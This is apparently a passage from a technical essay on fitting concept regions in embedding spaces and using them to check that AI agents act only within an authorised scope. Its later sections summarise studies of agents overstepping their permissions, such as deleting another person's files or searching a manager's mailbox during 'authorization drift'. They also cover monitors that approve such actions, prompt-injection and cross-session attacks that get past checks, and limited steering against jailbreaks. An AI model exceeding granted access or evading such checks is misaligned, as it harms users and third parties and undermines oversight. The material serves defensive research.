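Linear methods also do well in the experiments that favour regions. DAS, which learns a set of linear directions, beat the mixtures in six of the eight localisation tests. ReFT-r1, which learns one steering direction per concept from labelled examples, beat them at steering, and Chen and colleagues' linear classifier beat every method that lacked labels. These comparisons don't settle whether directions or regions describe a network better, because the linear methods had labels. But labels alone don't explain the results, because a simpler supervised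 method, which steers with the difference between two averages, did worse than the mixtures in most settings. Comparing one factor analyzer with many is more informative. Using many gave no benefit for facts about cities but more than doubled accuracy on answer position.

Directions can still describe concepts that lie on a curve. The loop of months lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to locate every month, but they don't show that the middle of the loop is empty. Someone checking whether a file is a build file could therefore use both a flat boundary and a density test. The boundary, learned from labelled files, would separate build files from build scripts, and the density test would catch activations unlike those of any file used to set the boundary.

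## Learning where the boundary lies

Anyone drawing a region's boundary has only a limited number of examples. A programmer might be able to provide a few hundred old build files, but the region has to classify every file the agent will ever encounter. Its errors are either false acceptances, which include something outside the concept, such as a build script, or false rejections, which exclude something inside it, such as compiled output from an unusual project.

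### Fitting a region to members alone

Suppose the only known members of a concept are (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and nobody has supplied any non-members. One option is to draw the smallest ball around them. David Tax and Robert Duin turned this idea into a method called support vector data description, which looks for the centre a and radius R that minimise

R² + λ Σ max(0, |xᵢ − a|² − R²)

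The first term, R², keeps the ball small, and the second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for every example left outside. If more than 1/λ examples were outside, raising R² slightly would reduce the total penalty by more than the increase in R², so at most 1/λ examples stay outside. With 100 examples and λ = 0.2, at most five are outside. With λ above 1, the ball encloses all of them.

The smallest ball around the four members is centred at (0, 0) with a radius of 4, so it also contains (0, 1.5), which is three times as far up as any member. Tax and Duin's method can also make the boundary follow the data more closely by replacing distances with another measure of similarity, but then somebody has to choose how closely.

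The Mahalanobis distance, which takes its name from the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, compares each deviation with how much the members vary in that direction:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the members' average and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. When the coordinates vary independently, D² is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its coordinate's variance. In the example, the variances are 8 and 0.125. All four members have a D² of 2, while (0, 1.5) has a D² of 2.25/0.125 = 18. A cutoff on D gives an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions. Any cutoff on D² between 2 and 18 classifies all five points correctly.

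The method needs a lot of examples. Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modelling Semantic Categories using Conceptual Neighborhood* that k examples span at most k − 1 dimensions and give no information about how far a concept extends in the others. With 99 build files and 768 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 670 directions, so the formula would divide by zero. A common fix is to add a small constant to every variance. Someone has to choose that constant, and it then sets the region's width in most dimensions.

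Researchers often use Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the method on 44 image models and found that its performance varied considerably. They connect this variation to large differences in the lengths of the models' internal vectors, which conflict with the Gaussian shape the method assumes. Rescaling every vector to length one consistently improved detection.

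EmbeddingGemma 2 already outputs vectors of length one. A language model's internal states generally differ in length, so scaling them to length one may be worth trying. Chen and colleagues also found that harmless text can look unusual in language models too, and scaling would not fix that.

### Setting the cutoff

The programmer still has to choose the ellipsoid's size by setting a limit on the distance D. One way is to set aside 99 build files, fit the ellipsoid to the others, compute D for each of the 99, and use the 95th smallest distance as the limit.

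If a new build file comes from the same source as the 99, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The file falls outside the region only if its distance takes one of the last five places, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. For a limit of 1%, the programmer would have to use the largest of the 99 distances as the cutoff, and a lower limit would require more files.

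This procedure is a simple case of conformal prediction. It works in any number of dimensions, even if the ellipsoid fits badly, because it uses only how the files rank on a single score. But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 files that the programmer might have set aside. For one particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. The guarantee no longer holds when new members stop resembling the old ones, for example because the programmer switched to another language whose compiler produces different files.

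### False acceptance depends on the non-members

The calibration does not limit false acceptance. If the distance were just a random number between 0 and 1, a new build file would still exceed the limit, the 95th smallest of 99 such numbers, 5% of the time, so the guarantee would hold. But the region would also accept about 95% of all other files.

Measuring false acceptance requires testing non-members, and the measured rate depends on which ones are tested. If the region accepts none of 300 test files from outside the concept, its false acceptance rate for files of that kind is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time. But if the 300 files were invoices and holiday photographs, the programmer still doesn't know how often the region wrongly accepts build scripts. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that isn't a build file,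 because nobody can list what an agent might come across.

### A tenth off every side

In high-dimensional spaces, small errors in a region's boundary cause large errors in its volume. Shortening each side of a 100-dimensional box by a tenth leaves 0.9^100 of its volume, or about 0.003%. Lengthening each side by a tenth multiplies the volume by almost 14,000. In 768 dimensions, shortening each side by just 1% leaves about 0.04% of the volume.

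Having many dimensions also makes it hard to set limits that keep most members. If a region has separate limits on 100 independent coordinates and should keep 95% of the members, each limit can exclude only about 0.05% of them, because 0.9995^100 is about 0.95. Only about one in 2,000 examples would lie beyond such a limit, so a few hundred examples can't show where to put it. New members often fall outside the hull of the old ones for a related reason. Calibrating one combined score avoids the need to set these separate limits, but it controls only false rejections. The ellipsoid may still contain an enormous amount of space where nobody has seen a file.

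The effect is much weaker in fewer dimensions. If ordinary files vary in only ten independent ways, a box whose sides each shrink by a tenth keeps 35% of its volume. The empty space starts to matter when a program searches for extreme cases, because it may find them in places where ordinary files never occur.

### Learning from neighbouring concepts

Non-members of a concept are most useful for learning its boundary when they lie close to it. Bouraoui and colleagues look for them among the members of conceptual neighbours, which are closely related concepts that don't overlap, such as fruit and vegetables or hamlets and villages. A settlement that falls between the known hamlets and the known villages should be one or the other, so without further information, a reasonable place for the boundary is about halfway.

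One method fits a single Gaussian to the examples of a category and its neighbours together. A new item must have a probability above 50% of belonging to this combined group, which gives the group an outer limit that Voronoi cells lack. A linear classifier then decides which category in the group the item belongs to.

To find neighbours, they took pairs of categories with many known members and tested whether modelling each pair jointly in this way worked better than modelling the two separately. They used the results to train a classifier that recognises neighbours from Wikipedia sentences that mention both categories, then applied it to categories with few known members. The table gives average scores in percent for categories with fewer than 50 known members in BabelNet, a large database of concepts.

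| Examples used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | 23.0 | 27.4 | 22.3 |
| Members and the four most similar sibling categories by cosine | 32.8 | 78.5 | 38.2 |
| Members and all sibling categories | 37.7 | 75.2 | 44.2 |
| Members and four predicted neighbours | 47.7 | 84.2 | 54.2 |

The regions fitted to members alone missed almost three quarters of the new members, so they were much too small or in the wrong place. Neighbours helped mainly by showing how far the region could safely extend. Choosing neighbours by cosine similarity worked worse than using every sibling.

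A badly chosen neighbour can put the boundary in the wrong place. For "bachelor's degree", the method picked "undergraduate degree", which means nearly the same thing, so the boundary ran through the middle of the concept and the F1 score was only 34%. "Sand dune" scored 71% with "drumlin", a hill shaped by a glacier, as its neighbour.

Even with four neighbours, more than half of the accepted items were wrong on average. That error rate may be tolerable for suggesting database entries that a person will check, but it would be far too high for deleting files. Better embeddings would probably lower it, since these experiments used word vectors from before 2020. Somebody would still have to identify build scripts and downloaded libraries as the neighbours of build files.

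### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use labelled examples from both sides to draw a boundary inside a language model. They call the result a safety polytope. A small network first converts the model's internal state into a list of features z, and the safe set contains every z for which

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

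Each φₖ is a direction and each ξₖ a threshold, so every condition is a half-space and supplies one face of the polytope.

The motivation for using a polytope comes from the theory of decision-making under constraints. If every rule caps an average cost, and costs are linear in some set of features, then the permitted feature averages form an intersection of half-spaces. This makes a polytope a natural choice but doesn't prove it is the right one, because the polytope tests each internal state separately rather than testing an average. A cap on average spending, for example, allows one large purchase after many small ones.

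Write vₖ = φₖ · z − ξₖ for the amount by which a state exceeds face k. In simplified form, the error for a safe example is

Σ max(0, m + vₖ)

and for an unsafe example it is

max(0, m − the largest vₖ)

where m is a safety margin. A safe example has to stay within every face, while an unsafe one needs to cross only one. Suppose the faces are x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, and an unsafe example is at (5, 1). It already crosses the first face, so the second has no reason to move. This allows different faces to specialise in different kinds of harm, which happened in the experiments even though the training labels did not include the kind of harm.

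The program can also use the polytope to correct an unsafe state. With the two faces above, the nearest safe point to (5, 1) is (4, 1). In a real model, the faces apply to the features rather than directly to the internal state, so the program uses gradient descent to search for a nearby state whose features are safe. The language model's weights stay the same.

Chen, As and Krause tested this method on three language models. It detected harmful inputs, and steering made deliberate attempts to get past the models' safeguards succeed less often. Each edit took 100 gradient steps, and some of the edited text was incoherent. A variant that refuses instead of steering lost accuracy on a standard benchmark. Their theory of how many examples the method needs is weak, so the evidence that the boundary is in the right place comes almost entirely from the tests.

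### How many faces does it take?

Chen, As and Krause tried up to 60 faces and found that the defence stopped improving at about 20 to 30. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate set of faces for each of 14 categories of harm. When the faces started in random directions on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, the best number ranged from 5 to 25. Many of the additional faces duplicated existing ones.

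Uehara and colleagues then used sparse autoencoder features and initialized the faces from clusters of unsafe examples. On Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model, two faces now worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with one category untested. They suggest that each kind of harm has a simple linear boundary in these features.

Using fewer faces may reduce accuracy. On Qwen2-1.5B, where both approaches could be compared, the autoencoder version was less accurate than the best random start in nine of the 14 categories. For child abuse, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 83.3%. Accuracy on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B was between 94.9% and 99.0%, but on the base version it was as low as 80.6%.

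Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat faces with cones. Each cone has an axis and an opening angle, and encloses unsafe states around the axis. At 90 degrees a cone becomes a half-space, and simple training tended to widen the cones to that angle. In one category, accuracy dropped to 53.5%. Training the axis first and then the angle solved this and raised accuracy to at least 93% in every category. On the instruction-tuned model, the best cones averaged 96.7%, about the same as the flat faces.

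All of these figures come from testing on examples from the same dataset as the training examples. They also combine false acceptances and false rejections into one number. Suppose a checker makes each kind of error 3% of the time, and one action in a thousand is unsafe. Among 100,000 actions, it would catch 97 of the 100 unsafe ones but also stop 2,997 safe ones, or about 31 for every unsafe one it caught.

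Both polytopes and cones exclude the known unsafe examples and treat the rest of the space as safe, including any state unlike those in training, unless a face happens to exclude it. This is a sensible default for a chatbot, because most conversations are harmless and people would soon stop using one that refused every unfamiliar request. An agent with permission to delete files instead needs a boundary around the files it may delete, so that unfamiliar files fall outside it.

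### Conservative concepts

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed such narrow boundaries, called conservative concepts. A conservative concept should be both simple and narrow. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these examples, but it also includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. "Exactly 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it excludes every new number.

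Taylor et al. (2016) consider a machine that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 scanned examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap and easy to produce. The narrowest concept contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, none of which the machine can copy exactly, so it would make nothing.

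More examples of non-screwdrivers may not solve this. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary objects and still fail when a machine searches for the highest-scoring object, because the search leads to strange cases that nobody thought to label. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and its region for "build files" wrongly accepts ten files out of 10,000. If those ten are databases larger than any build file, an agent that deletes the largest accepted files first will delete the databases first, even though the error rate on randomly chosen files is only 0.1%.

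The Arbital page makes the same point with a machine that cooks burritos. Showing the machine a burrito with one poison as an example of what not to make may not teach it to avoid another poison. Ordinary burritos are all free of poison, so a concept that stays close to them could exclude burritos with poisons that nobody listed.

Yudkowsky adds that the boundary should enclose burritos, not pictures of burritos, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical. He also extends the idea to plans, suggesting that a program could prefer the usual ways of reaching a goal and show the user any unusual step before taking it.

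One comment on the page proposes a simple version, training a classifier with a penalty for complexity and a penalty 100 times as large for false acceptances as for false rejections. If a false acceptance were really 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the classifier should accept an item only when its probability p of membership satisfies 100(1 − p) < p, which requires p to be above about 99%. The weighting is useful, but it penalises only the false acceptances that appear in the training data. A reply on the page points out that the data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

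Taylor et al. see problems with several other approaches. One could train a critic to tell new screwdrivers from the originals and accept only those it mistakes for originals. But the critic might reject perfectly good screwdrivers because their paint is a slightly different shade. One could instead compare only the important features, but the program that extracts them may miss some. Taylor et al. are also unsure whether "conservative" describes a definite kind of concept.

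Yudkowsky raises the more serious worry that a very capable system may find a dangerous option even within a conservative region if it searches hard enough for the best one. Narrowing the region leaves fewer dangerous options but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, objects that the learner could do this without a special method. He considers it hopeless to expect a system to extend "burrito" as people intended, but distinguishes this from defining a burrito as whatever a reliable judge would accept given enough time. A system rewarded for burritos that such a judge accepts already has a reason to stick to clear cases. Yudkowsky replies that building the judge looks harder than generalising cautiously from samples, because the judge might miss poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano thinks the judge needs to be only modestly more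 capable than the cook. If it inspects 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each one while keeping the total reasonable.

How to settle the disagreement depends on whether there is a reliable test for membership in the concept. Build files come close to having one, since we can move the file elsewhere, run the compiler again, and see whether an identical file appears. This test is slow, but it applies the definition of a build file directly, so it doesn't depend on where the file's embedding lies. There is no comparable test for "confidential" or "no longer needed", so a narrow region around known examples is more useful for those concepts.

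### Concept extrapolation

A conservative concept leaves out cases unlike the examples, even when a person would include them without hesitation. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, wants AI systems to extend concepts to such cases. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he describes a range from easy cases, such as a car in a new colour, to hard ones, where the old concept has more than one successor. "Temperature", for example, has split into a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

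Suppose every known build file was made by a compiler and was in a folder called "build". The definitions "made by a compiler" and "in the build folder" then fit the examples equally well, but only the second includes a handwritten script in that folder. Armstrong proposes generating both definitions, then either asking a person which is right or acting in a way acceptable under both.

The number of candidate features can be huge. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any single stroke of either digit would also separate the two groups. Unlabelled pictures help to narrow the choice, because if many of them show a zero above a one, the upper and lower digits are the features worth distinguishing. Similarly, an agent could learn from the unlabelled files on a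 disk that folder and origin don't always go together, before anybody tells it which one matters.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a simple platform game in which the player must collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and ran each agent on 50,000 levels.

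| Agent | Levels with the coin collected (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5 |
| Standard training | 59.1 |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4 |
| Asks a person to choose between them | 71.7 |

The standard agent had mostly learned to go right. It collected many coins only because they were on its path, and it sometimes jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The other two trained agents first explored 50 of the new levels without any rewards, and their algorithm produced two candidate goals. One agent then pursued the average of these goals. For the other, a person looked at two pictures and picked the one that showed success, which improved performance by about six percentage points.

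Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the problem of extending goals correctly is solvable, but one simple game is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, though some of those failures may reflect poor play rather than the wrong goal. Unlike the standard agent, it also practised on the new levels, and its algorithm is proprietary. Exploring 50 unfamiliar levels does no harm in a game, but an agent can't safely learn what to delete from a disk by trial and error.

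Armstrong suggests combining candidates by adding their logarithms. If m₁ and m₂ are a file's degrees of membership under two candidates, then

log m₁ + log m₂ = log(m₁m₂)

so the sum is high only if both memberships are high. A compiled file in the build folder might score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a script in the same folder 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The result is similar to the overlap of two regions, so with enough candidates it amounts to a conservative concept.

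Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. For example, a person might always want a high bank balance, or might want a high one until a certain date and a low one afterward. Both candidates fit everything the person has done so far, but after that date they have nothing in common to combine. Armstrong answered that one should ignore sudden reversals unless there is evidence for them, much as people ignore "grue". He accepted that conservative combination doesn't work for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder rather than a full method.

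This objection is less serious when the agent is deleting files. If the candidates classify a file differently, the agent can leave it alone with little harm. But an agent deciding whether to disconnect a server that may be under attack could do serious damage either way, so it would need to ask someone.

### How often an agent has to ask

Asking is useful only if the agent can eventually ask less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor to show it what to do. The agent never finds out how risky its own actions were. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series is the product of its chances at each step. At 99.9% per step, it would get through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, so a low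 average error rate is not enough.

They assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Formally, let x be the current situation and x′ an earlier one. Using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x, instead of the right action for x, can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L |x − x′|

for some constant L. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Roughly speaking, new situations can keep arriving where no earlier answer applies.

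The agent does better if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are spread out rather than concentrated on a few points chosen to cause trouble, then how often the agent asks the mentor and its additional risk compared with the mentor both approach zero over time. Balls have a finite VC dimension, so "delete whatever is inside this ball" would qualify, and the agent would learn the centre and radius. But if the programmer's actual rule doesn't match any ball, the theorem gives no guarantee for the class of balls.

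The assumption about similar situations can also fail in an embedding space. In Frias's tests, the instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug were 0.28 apart. If the right action for one is certain to be catastrophic for the other, L has to be at least 3.5. For the closest pair, which were 0.0245 apart, L has to be about 41. If a programmer's file and a colleague's file have identical embeddings, no value of L is large enough. An agent that used those embeddings to decide when to ask could apply the programmer's answer to the colleague's file without asking again.

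## Checking that an agent stays within an authorised concept

An agent that asks about every file saves little time, so it needs a way to settle most cases without asking. A separate program could do this by comparing each action the agent proposes with a region for the authorised concept, which is the kind of action or object a person has permitted, as that person described it.

The check has four parts:

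1. A person states a scope, such as "delete my old build files".
2. A program turns the statement into a region.
3. The program turns each proposed action into a point.
4. It tests whether the point is in the region, then allows or blocks the action.

Any part can fail while the other three work. The programmer may forget to exclude the files from the last release. The region may be too large and include build scripts. The point may be in the wrong place, because the text of a command doesn't show who owns the file. Or the program may find that an action is outside the region and allow it anyway because the damage looks small.

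Nobody appears to have published a system that uses a region learned from examples to authorise an agent's actions, so this is still a proposal. The evidence comes from related systems, such as language models that approve or block actions, access-control software that compares lists, and filters that apply learned regions to people's requests.

### Rules that nobody stated

Several coding agents have a permission checker, usually a separate language model that approves or blocks actions for the user. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent carried out 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. A reference answer for each task defines which objects the agent may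 change, and an action is out of scope if it affects anything else.

The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the agent's out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of its authorised ones. Qwen Code's checker approved 80% and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%. So the Qwen Code and Codex checkers blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorised ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

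Yang and colleagues then sent the same actions to stronger models. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 actions, the number of authorised actions that Claude Code blocked rose from 23 to 134.

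The main problem was that the requests left out rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any tool the agent had used. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. The high miss rates therefore partly measure how badly the checkers guessed unstated rules, and a human assistant given the same request might have guessed wrong too.

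The researchers then added a sentence to each request to state the permitted scope, and asked the checkers about the same recorded actions again. The table gives percentages.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope statement | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
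| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers don't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds on the same 24 actions.

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a cutoff would not normally achieve. But the scope statements came from the reference answers, which also defined the labels, and eight statements were enough to reproduce every label. The experiment shows that checkers can apply a complete rule much better than they can guess one. It doesn't show that people would write complete rules, and it didn't test partial or mistaken ones.

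The agents also did better when they were told the scope. Under the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the scope statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

When a person doesn't fully specify the scope, a default could fill some of the gaps. *OverAct* (2026) defines the authorised scope as the smallest set of tools sufficient for the request. For "delete my old build files", this definition would permit a tool that lists files and one that deletes them, but not one that sends email. It would not determine which files the agent may delete.

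### A scope with named attributes

One of the scope statements in Yang and colleagues' experiment permits deleting only artifacts that are in the working environment dev, owned by the user alex, and part of the software component auth. This scope is also a region, but its coordinates are named attributes instead of numbers that a network learned. The region includes an artifact at (dev, alex, auth) but not one at (dev, maria, auth).

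Suppose the company has 3 environments, 40 users and 25 components, which makes 3,000 combinations. The full statement permits one of them. If the user forgets the owner, it permits 40, and if the user also forgets the component, it permits 1,000. Each missing condition multiplies the size of the region by the number of possible values for that condition.

Containment works as it does for boxes, except that each attribute has a list of permitted values instead of a lower and an upper limit. If one scope permits Alex's artifacts in auth and another permits Alex's artifacts in auth or billing, the first lies inside the second, provided the other conditions are the same. Anyone can check this by comparing the lists. The boundary between users is also exact, because a file that belongs to Maria does not partly count as Alex's.

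Numerical attributes fit the same scheme, so "old" could mean at least 365 days since the last change. "Build file" is harder because most file systems don't record whether a compiler produced a file. Somebody has to supply that coordinate by inspecting the file or testing whether the compiler can produce it again.

The checker may not see an attribute even when it is recorded. For example, a command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, while the owner appears in the output of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues ran a common checking procedure with nine language models. When the models were given the scope but no tool outputs, they missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, about as many as without a stated scope (55%). Adding the outputs reduced this to 4%. Across all types of action, adding the outputs reduced misses from 9% to 2%, and also showing the models each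 target's current attributes reduced them to 1%.

Without a stated scope, the same information didn't help, since a file belonging to Maria can't show that an action is out of scope if no rule mentions owners. The models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions by default, 62% with tool outputs, and 59% with the attributes added as well.

Codex's checker also failed at the last part of the check. It rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with explicit scopes, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a remark that the action was small or reversible. A more accurate region would not have prevented these approvals, because the checker had already rated the actions' authorisation as low.

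### Exact containment of permissions

Access-control software has long compared requests with lists of permissions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends this to agents that pass work on to other agents. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a list X of actions that an agent may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the software computes

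S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

so the second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, along with the prohibitions from either. Suppose an agent may read and delete files in the folders "build" and "logs", and it delegates to a cleaning agent whose role allows reading, deleting and emailing files in "build". The cleaning agent may then read and delete files in "build", but it may not email them. Its scope lies inside the first agent's by construction, however many times the agents delegate.

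*DelegateGuard* (2026) makes a similar comparison whenever one agent hands authority to another. If the second agent's permissions would add an outside web address as a destination for data, the software rejects them before that agent receives any work.

Exact scopes can very effectively stop actions outside them. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) exposed five small language models to malicious instructions in 128 scenarios, recorded the actions each model requested, and then submitted the same requests under broad and narrow permissions. With broad permissions, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to harmful actions, depending on the model. With narrow permissions, none did. This is true almost by definition, since an action counted as harmful only if it was outside the task's scope, and the software rejected everything outside that scope. The result confirms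 that the software worked, but the scopes were supplied by hand for each scenario rather than inferred from a user's words.

An exact list can be inspected line by line, but it covers only what somebody listed. *SecureGARD* (2026) points out that a rule written for one tool may not apply to another tool with the same effect. For instance, a rule for a "delete" command may not cover a "move to trash" command. The paper's software therefore describes actions by their effects and the roles of their parameters.

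Lists can also be too coarse. When Muruaga inserted attacks directly into an agent's sequence of actions, 18 of 609 succeeded despite the software. In 14 of the 18, the attack was of the same type as the user's task. For example, a scope that permits writing to a calendar permits both the event the user wanted and the one an attacker added. The restrictions also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed across 949 test cases, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval of sensitive actions and by 13.9 points without it.

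Scopes stated in ordinary language can't be compared as lists until somebody defines how to compare them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". A person sees this at once, but an exact comparison of the words doesn't reveal it. Learned containment, such as the boxes for prompts, might help here.

### Near relatives of a learned region

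A learned region might also cover cases that nobody listed. A region fitted to the output of several compilers could include files from a new compiler, while a list of file extensions would not. The closest published system is probably *ILION* (Chitan, 2026), which compares an agent's role with each action it proposes. It represents each as a list of 21 features, such as whether the text involves reading, exporting or sensitive data, and blocks the action if the cosine similarity between the two lists is below a cutoff. One of its settings implies a cutoff of 0.6, which allows every action within about 53 degrees of the role.

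This is a round region with a point at its centre. The 21 features come from word lists that Chitan wrote, not from training on examples. The software also tests separately for signs of known attacks. On 380 invented scenarios, half of them harmless, it blocked 80% of the attacks and 7.9% of the harmless actions, compared with 88% and 29.5% for a commercial filter. Chitan designed both the software and the scenarios, so these figures may overstate how well the software works. Frias found this kind of cosine rule unreliable in other software.

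Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, do learn regions from examples, but to decide whether a chatbot should handle a request. They embed known requests of each type and divide them into two clusters, because people can ask for the same thing in quite different words. Each cluster k gets a centre and a radius

rₖ = μₖ + λσₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of its examples' distances from the centre. The distance is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The software accepts a request if it falls within at least one cluster's radius.

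λ has a large effect. On one dataset, Xu and colleagues set it to 0.5. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own examples would lie beyond its radius, although other clusters might admit some of them. With λ = 1, the figure would be 16%. The method detected out-of-scope requests better than all seven alternatives tested. Every method did worse as the number of known request types grew, because more of the out-of-scope requests resembled a permitted one.

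Some work on robots and spacecraft is closer to controlling actions. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to reject text commands unlike any known type, and suggests keeping a system within safe regions of the embedding space. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes tests that predict whether a robot will fail by comparing the embedding of its current action with those from successful and failed attempts. These tests don't check whether the robot was authorised to take the action.

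The edge of a learned region can also be misplaced even after careful calibration. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies a filter that compares texts produced by AI agents. Its cutoff allowed at most three of 192 legitimate calibration replies to trigger an alert. If new replies came from the same source, about four in 192 should have exceeded the cutoff, but 15 of 192 did with one agent model and 69 of 192 with another. The new replies probably differed from the ones used for calibration.

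A learned region could still be useful inside an exact scope. For example, the exact scope might permit deletions only in the programmer's own folder, and the learned region would select the build files there. An action would need to pass both tests, so the learned region could only narrow the permissions, and its errors would stay within limits that a person can read. If the region wrongly included a script in that folder, the agent might delete the script, but it could not delete a colleague's files or send anything over the network.

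### Permitted steps with a prohibited result

Testing one action at a time misses some violations. Suppose a programmer allows an agent to delete old release archives as long as one remains. When two are left, the agent may delete either one but not both. If the region contains the point for each deletion, testing them separately allows the agent to carry out one after the other.

The point could instead represent the state that the action would produce. If one of its coordinates is the number of archives left, the rule becomes a half-space where that coordinate is at least 1. The first deletion passes because one archive remains, but the second fails because it would leave none. This works only if somebody thought to include the relevant coordinate.

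Muruaga's software keeps a history of the agent's actions instead. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and permission to send external email, but using both in one session could leak the documents. The list X prohibits such pairs. Without the software, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. This result depends on the list being complete. On another benchmark, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

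The history also resets with each session, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it in the next. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, studied attacks spread over many sessions, each harmless by itself. In the harder of two test sets, no single session revealed the attack. Language models were about half as successful at detecting attacks on this set as on the easier one, whether they judged one session at a time or read the whole log at once. These tests used one family of models and 54 scenarios per set.

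Agents also exceed their scope gradually without any attacker. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define authorization drift as an agent expanding its own access while pursuing the user's goal. In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record contains everything the agent needs, but the agent also looks through private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Under their definition, at least one step breaks a rule by itself, but that step can still look harmless because an earlier result makes it seem like the natural next step.

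The evaluation covered 13 language models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. Models that completed more than 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that drifted least, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of the tasks. Drift was avoidable in most cases, since 86% of the tasks analysed were completed without drift in at least one run.

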